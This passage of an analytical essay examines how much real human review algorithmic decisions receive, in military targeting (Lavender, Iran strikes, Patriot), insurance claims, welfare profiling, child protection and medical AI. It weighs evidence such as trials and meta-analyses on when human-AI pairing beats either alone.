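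Green (2022) proposes requiring government agencies to provide empirical evidence for any human oversight they promise, and to win democratic approval, before they adopt an algorithm. A staffing calculation like this one would be an easy first test.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known allegation of hasty review comes from the war in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. His investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), they said up to 37,000 people were marked in the first weeks of the war.

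One officer, "B.", described spending 20 seconds on each target and checking dozens a day, and claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At first the officers looked for errors by the machine. Later they checked only that the target was a man, which they could do by listening to his voice, according to Common Dreams. The army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had picked someone, according to the extract in Longreads.

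The officers also described an internal assessment in which about one in ten identifications was wrong. Nobody has independently audited that figure. If it held for all 37,000 people, the system wrongly marked about 3,700, and a check of the target's sex could have caught only the women among them. In 2024 Human Rights Watch examined Israeli military publications and found methods that could link a person to an armed group because he shared a chat group with members or often changed his phone or address. It couldn't fully establish what data Lavender used. But if Lavender used such signals, a man who kept moving because of the bombing could have looked suspicious, and the voice check would have confirmed him as a target.

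The Israeli military rejected the account in a statement to the Guardian, saying it had no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts.

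The two sides are partly talking about different things, since the IDF describes what its directives required and the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that Lavender could have been a useful starting point if the IDF had employed enough analysts to study each of the 37,000 names further. At half an hour per name, 100 analysts working eight-hour days would have needed about 23 days, which seems within reach of a large intelligence service. But half an hour is not long to decide whether to kill someone, and at ten hours per name the same analysts would have needed well over a year.

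According to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence official told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". That depended on how fast commanders wanted targets, and officers' testimony reported in TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* suggests that commanders wanted a continuous supply. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that another system had produced 100 targets in one day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas the army had previously produced 50 a year. These figures refer to targets nominated, not targets struck. If each of the older targets had taken one analyst a working week, the army would have needed about 500 analysts to examine 100 a day as carefully.

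Ben Daniel (2026) goes further in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, arguing that AI gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". If the officers described the 20-second check accurately, it supports the claim about appearance, but it can't show what the commanders intended.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to check whether it accepted the procedure on a claim for the diagnosis given. If it didn't, the claim went to one of Cigna's doctors to refuse. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 claims took about ten seconds.

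The figure of 1.2 seconds is an average, because the doctors signed claims in batches, and nobody timed a doctor looking at one file. The total time may be more informative. At that average, 300,000 refusals took 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 70 doctors over the same two months.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it sped up payments to doctors for common, low-cost procedures, and that the review came after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. Patients could still receive the bill, and some sued in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed.

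Cigna's defence is somewhat persuasive if these refusals were clerical, because checking whether two codes match takes no medical training. But in that case the doctor's signature added nothing. Any refusal that did require medical judgement needed more than 1.2 seconds.

### A thousand targets a day in Iran

Michael Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the American bombing of Iran in 2025, has described how Central Command built a system to attack "over a thousand targets every 24 hours". Kurilla said his successor used it again in the 2026 war, Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

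An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes to get roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. That would be the actual review time only if one person made every decision in turn. If 50 teams worked in parallel, each would have 72 minutes per target. Planners had probably also prepared many of the targets before the war began. The Pentagon hasn't published the number of teams or the time they spent, so the 86 seconds is a measure of the campaign's pace and can't be compared directly with B.'s 20 seconds.

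The pace of targeting still sets a minimum for staffing. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each spend half an hour on every target, 1,000 targets a day take 1,500 hours of work, or 125 people on 12-hour shifts. The US military could find that many people, but it would need them trained, cleared and in place on the first day of a war.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. A Pentagon official added that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. Both statements are about who decides, not how much that person can examine before deciding. The latter worried some witnesses at a congressional hearing in September, who testified that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than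 humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Haste may also affect some parts of a decision more than others. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. An essay in War on the Rocks gives the example of an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also involved in secret ceasefire talks. Killing him could end the talks, a risk that a map wouldn't show. An officer short of time will probably drop the policy question first, because the law requires her to answer the legal one. The essay also points out that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

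### Watching a system that is usually right

Giving a person more time doesn't help much if her job is to wait for a rare mistake. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of the jumps within the first half hour. A person on the loop of an automated system has a similar task, but when something happens she may have only seconds to work out what it is.

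Two accidents with the American air-defence system Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq illustrate the danger. Patriot's computer tracks and classifies objects and can launch missiles at them. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an anti-radar missile, and the battery's operators fired in what they believed was self-defence. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after operators again mistook a friendly plane for a missile.

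The British inquiry into the first accident found several causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the system's criteria for recognising an anti-radar missile were too broad. The battery's crew lacked the communications to get a wider picture of the airspace. Their training had focused on recognising threats and paid too little attention to false alarms, so the human check could fail even if nobody was lazy or careless.

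The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriots had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also reported that Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Dozens of batteries could each observe many of those flights, so there were potentially millions of chances to mistake a friendly plane for an enemy. With three million such chances, a system that made a fatal mistake once in a million would make three.

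An individual operator would still rarely see an error. If a system makes one mistake in 10,000 classifications and she watches 100 a day, she will see one mistake every 100 days on average. In the meantime, she gets little practice at classifying objects herself. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work that kept people skilled and leaves them with the unusual cases that need the most skill. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the Patriot accidents for the US Army, concluded that supervising an automated system takes more expertise than the army had assumed.

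### The Polish clerks who could change the score

A reviewer who has enough time and sees a mistake still needs to feel free to correct it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could get. The tool was a simple formula with 24 questions, not machine learning. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, had no access to most employment programmes. The counsellor who interviewed them could change the profile the software assigned.

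Counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases in the scheme's first months, according to 2015 labour ministry figures cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* also puts the early rate at just under 1 in 100. The share remained below 4% in later figures.

Nearly half of counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so the practice was not limited to a few of them. With an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor, changing 0.58% of profiles works out at one or two changes each.

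The low override rate is unlikely to mean that the formula was nearly always right. The ministry had tuned the formula so that a fixed share of people fell into each profile, and had not tested whether the scores predicted who would find work. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres found profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted changes.

The rules discouraged counsellors from changing the profile. They had to type a justification for any change, but could accept the profile without explanation. The software displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded all changes, and the ministry could inspect them. The ministry's handbook told counsellors they could change a profile if the person's attitude didn't seem to match his answers, which encouraged them to doubt the person more than the formula.

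Counsellors also had very little time. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. One understaffed office was processing 60 to 70 people a day. Spending five minutes on a written justification would have roughly doubled the time for that person while others waited. AlgorithmWatch names lack of time as the main reason for the low rate, but adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned their decision.

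*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to overrule it, but sometimes worked around it in ways that left no visible trace. Counsellors decided which answers to tick, so they could influence the profile without officially overriding it. For example, the list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work had 22 options but left out homelessness, and one counsellor described ticking "too much competition" if the main obstacle was the lack of an address. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

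Practice varied from office to office. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that many clerks treated the computer's answer as final, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted the profile to suit the person in front of them. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish scheme, attributes such differences to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, whereas earlier research concentrated on the reviewer's cognitive limits.

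Because of these workarounds, the 0.58% understates how much the counsellors influenced the results, and it doesn't show whether their influence helped. One counsellor may tick a kinder answer and spare someone an unfair score, while another may tick a harsher one out of prejudice, and auditors will find neither in the override log. The government abolished the system in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against its legal basis.

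The same worry about justifications came up in workshops held for a Dutch study, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026). The workshops were about Avola, a rule-based tool that helps a city's caseworkers assess who is eligible for welfare. The city stresses in its public register of algorithms that the caseworker has the final say. A legal adviser from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register can't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, and they might have to justify any departure from Avola in a report that quality-assurance staff check. This scenario comes from a study with eight participants, none of them caseworkers, so it isn't evidence that the city's staff actually felt this pressure, though the Polish case makes it plausible.

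### Staying close to nH Predict

A performance target can restrict a reviewer more than a form can. nH Predict is a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. It uses data on similar past patients to estimate how many days of care an older patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital.

In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth's managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's predictions, after an earlier target of 3%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across a case manager's patients, she could let one patient stay longer only by shortening another's stay. Recovery times vary by days or weeks even among similar patients, so staff who went by each patient's needs would often have missed the target.

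Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota the same month, alleging that it used the tool in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care, and that it disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the tool's predictions. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide that helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need. The company says it bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms, and considers the lawsuit meritless.

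In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue, partly because UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. He didn't rule on whether the allegations were true.

Even if a doctor made every formal decision, as UnitedHealth says, the families could still have a good case. A doctor who signs a refusal relies on the case manager's account of the patient's progress. If the case manager had to finish within five hours of a prediction, the tool had influenced the decision before the doctor saw it.

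### Why agreement is often the safe choice

In all these workplaces, a reviewer may expect more trouble for wrongly rejecting the system's advice than for wrongly accepting it. Let *q* be the chance, in her own judgement, that a recommendation is wrong. Let *A* be the blame she expects if she accepts a wrong recommendation, *D* the blame if she rejects a right one, and *w* the burden of justifying a rejection. If she thinks only of herself, she overrides when

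*qA* > (1 − *q*)*D* + *w*.

If the two kinds of blame are equal and she doesn't have to justify anything, she overrides whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If *D* is four times *A*, she needs to be more than 80% sure that the recommendation is wrong. If *w* is also half of *A*, she needs to be more than 90% sure. In that last case, she signs recommendations even when she is between 50% and 90% sure that they are wrong.

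She has judged the case for herself and may well be right, so this isn't automation bias. Teaching her about over-trust in machines would not change her decision.

*D* can exceed *A* even if the penalties for the two mistakes are identical. If auditors examine 40% of overrides but only 10% of agreements, a benefits clerk is four times as likely to be questioned about a wrong override as about a wrong agreement. The Polish software created this imbalance by drawing attention to every change. A clerk who wrongly accepts a refusal can say that she followed the system, and nobody will question her decision if the claimant never complains.

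A hospital doctor's incentives are different because they depend on what the AI recommends. In an experiment with mock jurors, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found that people were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it than if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits therefore has a strong reason to agree when the AI flags an abnormality. When the AI finds nothing, she risks little by ordering another scan, so fear of blame may push her to disagree.

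An officer who rejects a nominated target may later have to explain why an enemy unit he could have destroyed killed his own soldiers. If he approves a strike on the wrong building, he can point to the intelligence, the lawyer and the software, and the victims may have no way to complain. But War on the Rocks notes that commanders risk their careers and potentially their liberty if they get a targeting decision wrong. How much this risk matters depends on how often someone investigates, and an army that carries out 1,000 strikes a day will struggle to investigate many of them.

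### The case for speed

Careful reviews take time, and people can suffer while they wait. If a benefits office receives 1,000 recommendations to pay a claim, 20 of them wrong, ten caseworkers who divide them up and spend half an hour on each will need just over seven working days. The 980 people with correct recommendations will wait three or four days on average so that the office can correct the other 20. If the caseworkers spent two minutes on each recommendation, everyone would have an answer within half a day.

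If another 1,000 recommendations arrive every day, the slower office falls behind by 860 a day. After two working weeks it has a backlog of 8,600, and someone who applies then will wait almost three months. A family without money for food could easily be better off with a slightly inaccurate decision today than with a perfect one almost three months later.

The argument for quick review is much weaker when the system recommends a refusal. A person who is about to lose a benefit gains nothing from losing it sooner, and the office can keep paying her while it checks the recommendation. Cigna's patients had already been treated, so a slower review might have delayed payments to their doctors but wouldn't have delayed anyone's care.

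Delay is more dangerous in medicine when treatment depends on the result. A patient with a bleed in the brain can deteriorate within minutes, and a radiologist who takes twice as long over each scan gets to the last patient in the queue twice as late. Slow approvals can also leave people untreated, as they did for a month with the Oklahoma farmer who needed a back injection. A hospital therefore has to judge a review by how many patients got worse in the queue as well as by the errors it catches.

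The military case is strongest for defence against an incoming missile. The Patriot system's designers gave the computer so much control because heavy missile attacks leave no time for discussion. A crew that waited for certainty could die, along with the people it was protecting. In an offensive campaign, the side that observes and decides faster can strike before the enemy moves, and an army that reviews every target at length may lose soldiers to targets it hasn't yet reviewed. War on the Rocks accepts that Western armies have to match their adversaries' pace, but argues that they should redesign oversight to fit that pace instead of abandoning it.

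Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, defends Lavender on similar grounds. Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* summarises her argument that Israel was under time pressure because Hamas held more than 240 hostages, foreign governments wanted a shorter war and the army relied on reservists who couldn't serve indefinitely. The United States, by contrast, had almost two decades in Afghanistan to study its targets. She argues that Israel might have had to fight with less precise methods if it had relied on manual checks alone, and that human analysts also make mistakes and have biases.

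Critics of the 20-second check should take the pressures Neustein describes into account. But those pressures built up over weeks and months, whereas a Patriot crew has to react in seconds. They may explain why Israel wanted software to search its intelligence, but not why an officer would have had only 20 seconds to check a man who was at home with his family.

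## When a person and an AI together decide better than either alone

A reviewer can correct some of an AI's errors and add some of her own, so review improves the results only if she corrects more errors than she adds. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay a claim, this depends only on the AI's error rate, how often the reviewer overrides the AI when it is wrong, and how often she overrides it when it is right.

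### The error rate after review

Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *c* the correct override rate and *w* the wrong override rate. The reviewer changes a share *c* of the wrong outputs. As there are only two possible answers, changing a wrong one makes it right. The errors she leaves in place make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases. The AI is right in the other 1 − *e* of cases, and she turns a share *w* of those into mistakes. The final error rate is therefore

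*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Suppose an AI decides 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, and a human reviewer corrects 200 of those 500 errors. If she also changes 3% of the AI's correct decisions, she adds 285 new errors, and the final error rate is 5.85%, which is worse than the AI alone. If she changes only 1% of them, she adds 95, and the rate falls to 3.95%.

Suppose an AI gets a fraction *e* of cases wrong, and a human reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of its errors but wrongly overturns a fraction *w* of its correct decisions. Review reduces errors only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*w*, or equivalently, only if *c*/*w* is larger than (1 − *e*)/*e*. This condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves, because (1 − *e*)/*e* rises as *e* falls.

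| AI's error rate | How many times likelier she must be to change a wrong output than a right one | Highest tolerable wrong override rate if she catches 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

People in the first Wharton puzzle experiment overrode the AI's wrong answers 20.2% of the time and its right answers 7.3% of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, those rates would produce a final error rate of about 11%. People would probably behave differently with a system that was nearly always right, so this figure isn't a forecast.

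Complementarity is a stricter test because the joint error rate must also be lower than the reviewer's own. If she would be wrong in 3% of cases working alone, a joint rate of 3.95% is better than the AI's 5% but worse than not using the AI. Like the deferral rule, the formula gives all errors equal weight.

### A randomised trial in child protection

Some of the strongest evidence from real decisions comes from a large Colorado county, where social workers decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial there that covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

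Three or four teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to go through new reports. For each report, a team heard the caller's allegation read aloud, looked up the family's records and discussed the case until everyone agreed whether to send an investigator. Teams sent an investigator in about 30% of cases.

For a randomly chosen group of households, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score came from a fairly simple statistical model that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. A score of 15 corresponded to a 14% chance and a score of 20 to a 48% chance. The model relied mostly on the household's past contact with child protection and didn't use the new allegation. Managers encouraged the teams to look at the score but didn't require it, and the teams could decide as they liked. According to their notes, they consulted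 it in at least 73% of decisions.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from across the state, which don't depend on whether child protection staff chose to investigate.

| Outcome | Change when the tool was available | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index of harm | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Admissions with an injury | −21% | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions | −13% | 0.112 |
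| Visits related to substance abuse or exposure | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits with a confirmed maltreatment code | −16% | 0.585 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Injury admissions fell from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child. The 95% confidence interval implied by the published figures runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%, so the estimated 21% fall is promising but uncertain. The combined index's p-value is only just below 0.05. Grimon and Mills had specified the index's six components in advance, but not how they would combine them.

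Two other results make a real effect more plausible. All six components moved in the right direction. And in 11% of the cases assigned to the tool, the score was temporarily unavailable when workers tried to see it, and those children did about as well as the control group. But the trial found no significant change in repeat reports or in removals to foster care.

When the teams had the tool, they investigated different families, but not more families or more high-scoring children. Investigators found an injury on 6% of the children they visited when the teams didn't have the tool and about 11% when they did. With the tool, the teams' notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes somewhat more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a long family history, so they could think about what the new allegation added. The evidence fits that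 explanation, but word counts in meeting notes can't establish what people were thinking.

The findings on disparities are much less certain. Without the tool, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families suffered more harm than others. The estimates suggest that the tool reduced these gaps by half or more, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a problem with a software command.

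In the trial, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk scores than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were similar. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decision, because state law requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills estimated the result for such a group from the control group. They ranked the children in the control group by score and assumed that the algorithm would have selected the top 30% for investigation, the same share as the teams did. They then compared these hypothetical choices with the teams' actual ones.

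| Team's choice | Algorithm's choice | Estimated harm to the child |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | What actually happened |
| Don't investigate | Don't investigate | What actually happened |
| Investigate | Don't investigate | What actually happened, assuming that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation |
| Don't investigate | Investigate | What actually happened, minus an assumed benefit from the investigation |

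The assumption in the third row favors the algorithm, because it implies that skipping an investigation never hurts anyone. Grimon and Mills didn't know how large the benefit in the fourth row should be, so they tried a range of values. The teams with the tool still did slightly better for realistic values, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The paper's abstract states that human-algorithm complementarity "would outperform algorithmic automation", which is a stronger claim than this result supports. The teams with the tool may well have decided better than the algorithm alone, but the data are also compatible with a tie. The algorithm was also a weak baseline, since nobody had designed it to decide alone and it did not use the allegation. A model that could read the allegation might be much harder to outperform.

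Grimon and Mills also estimated, with fewer assumptions, that relying on the algorithm alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did without it. They found no sign that the extra investigations would have protected those children better.

### When the scores were miscalculated

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to see what child abuse hotline workers do when a risk score is wrong. The county's hotline introduced a score from 1 to 20 in August 2016. Database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of real information about a family, so the system showed call workers the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores that workers saw with those the model should have produced.

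Some high scores carried a "mandatory" label, which meant a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers referred 66% of all cases with this label for investigation, but only 57% of those that had it by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers referred almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The workers had noticed a real difference between these families, because after investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

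They could do this because they knew what the caller had said and could look directly at the county's records, which still contained the information missing from the score. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

The results don't show how often workers were right to override the tool, because a miscalculated score can happen to suit the case and a correctly calculated one can be a bad guide if the allegation is serious. Most of the errors were also small, and workers still followed 57% of the mistaken mandatory labels. They compensated for the fault in individual cases but apparently didn't realise that the tool was broken.

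### What the average experiment finds

Most experiments are less encouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. A newer analysis by the same team, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers only generative AI, such as language models, and draws on almost entirely different studies. Both express differences in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the person and the AI did better together.

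| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the person alone | +0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

On average, people do better with AI than without it, but the pair does worse than the better of the two alone. The newer analysis calls for some caution because AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Also, only 171 of its 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second row is based on a small part of the data. But the newer analysis agrees with the older, conventional one, which makes a large mistake less likely.

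In the 2024 analysis, when the person was better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding the person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own.

Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from one set of experiments, in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. The AI got 27 of every 100 pictures wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those to reach 90%. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

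The 2024 analysis found losses from pairing people with AI when they chose between set options, as caseworkers and commanders usually do. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it found a small gain that could be due to chance. Explanations and confidence levels made no clear difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with better results compared with the person alone, and pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. These are correlations between studies, so other differences between the experiments may explain them.

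*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the 2024 results are too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. It re-examined the same 74 papers and found tentative evidence of better results when participants were told whether their answers were right. This fits the Wharton experiment, in which feedback and a small payment made people more selective.

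The Colorado trial is consistent with these averages. Its social workers had information that the algorithm lacked, much as the bird-watchers had an advantage over their algorithm. The law also required people to make the decisions, so the county needed to know whether the teams decided better with the tool than without it. Both analyses suggest that people usually do.

### Breast screening in Sweden

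The best evidence from medicine comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the rest (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

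The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Many of these are cancers that the screening missed.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

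The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This meets the trial's goal of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, but it doesn't show that AI cuts interval cancers, despite AusDoc's headline. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant and came from invasive cancers rather than in-situ ones, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so.

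Radiologists achieved this with 44% less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A health service short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the system for that reason alone.

MASAI compared two whole screening arrangements and had no group in which the AI decided by itself, so it can't show that radiologists and AI together do better than either alone. It does show that a hospital can safely use an AI to decide which scans get a second reader, at least with this software and these radiologists. The benefits outweighed any harm from the AI's wrong suggestions.

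### Radiologists who gained little from good advice

Accurate advice from an AI doesn't always improve a person's decisions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 180 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

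The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both were based on the same X-ray. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to have either the AI or a radiologist decide a case alone than to have a radiologist use the AI's advice.

Language models have produced a similar result. In a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, doctors scored 76% on written cases with help from GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 scored 92% alone. Newer models are more capable, so the gap is probably harder for a doctor to close. But these were written cases, and a doctor may be better than a model at questioning and examining a real patient.

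### Clinical decisions without a case-by-case check

If a clinician adds little to some decisions, a health service may be tempted to stop requiring her approval. In the UK, a system called DERM assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions from patients with suspected cancer. If it classifies a lesion as harmless, some hospitals let it discharge the patient without a dermatologist seeing the photograph. In 2025, NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments, conditionally recommended DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence.

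Suppose 60 of 1,000 referred patients have cancer, and the system recognises 97% of the cancers and clears 40% of the healthy patients. It would correctly discharge 376 people and wrongly discharge about two who have cancer. This could be worthwhile if it saved 378 appointments and let dermatologists see the other 622 patients sooner, but not if dermatologists would have caught both cancers and had time to see everyone.

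There are good reasons for caution. Evidence on how well the system works on black and brown skin is limited, so its average accuracy may not apply to every patient. A dermatologist who meets the patient might also notice a second lesion that nobody photographed. Unless the hospital follows up the patients it discharges, it may never learn which cancers it missed.

In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing an AI that renews prescriptions. It covers about 190 common drugs, excluding pain medication, ADHD drugs and injectables, and each renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. The AI checks the patient's prescription history, asks medical questions and refers uncertain cases to a doctor. Supporters hope that fewer people will run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment.

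State and federal laws don't normally let an AI handle prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its requirements and that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it won't intervene. Utah also agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company if the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

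In phase one of Utah's AI prescription pilot, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that in phase two, doctors would review renewals only afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review described a plan to let the AI work autonomously on a class of drugs once doctors had reviewed 250 prescriptions in that class.

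About three months into Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI for prescription refills, the state reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Results for the first five months, released in May, showed that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

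The 91% doesn't measure the AI's accuracy. Doctors overrode 9% of its recommendations to renew, or between six and seven of every 100 requests. If the doctors were right every time, a pharmacy in phase two would receive those six or seven unsuitable renewals before any doctor saw them. If the doctors were only being cautious, the overrides delayed treatment unnecessarily. The 9% equals *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*, so it isn't enough to work out *e*, *c* and *w* separately. Doctronic classed the disagreements it analysed for the state's three-month report as minor-to-moderate risk at worst, which is reassuring if the independent review confirms it.

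Most members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter in April calling on the state to suspend the pilot. The board said that nobody had consulted it and that safe renewals need a licensed clinician. State officials refused, pointing out that a doctor was reviewing every decision. This is a fair defence of phase one, but it doesn't apply to phase two, which removes that review. The American Medical Association's chief executive has also warned that using AI without a doctor's input poses serious risks to patients and clinicians. Becker's Hospital Review reports concerns that the AI might miss subtle signs or drug interactions, and that people with addictions could try to manipulate it.

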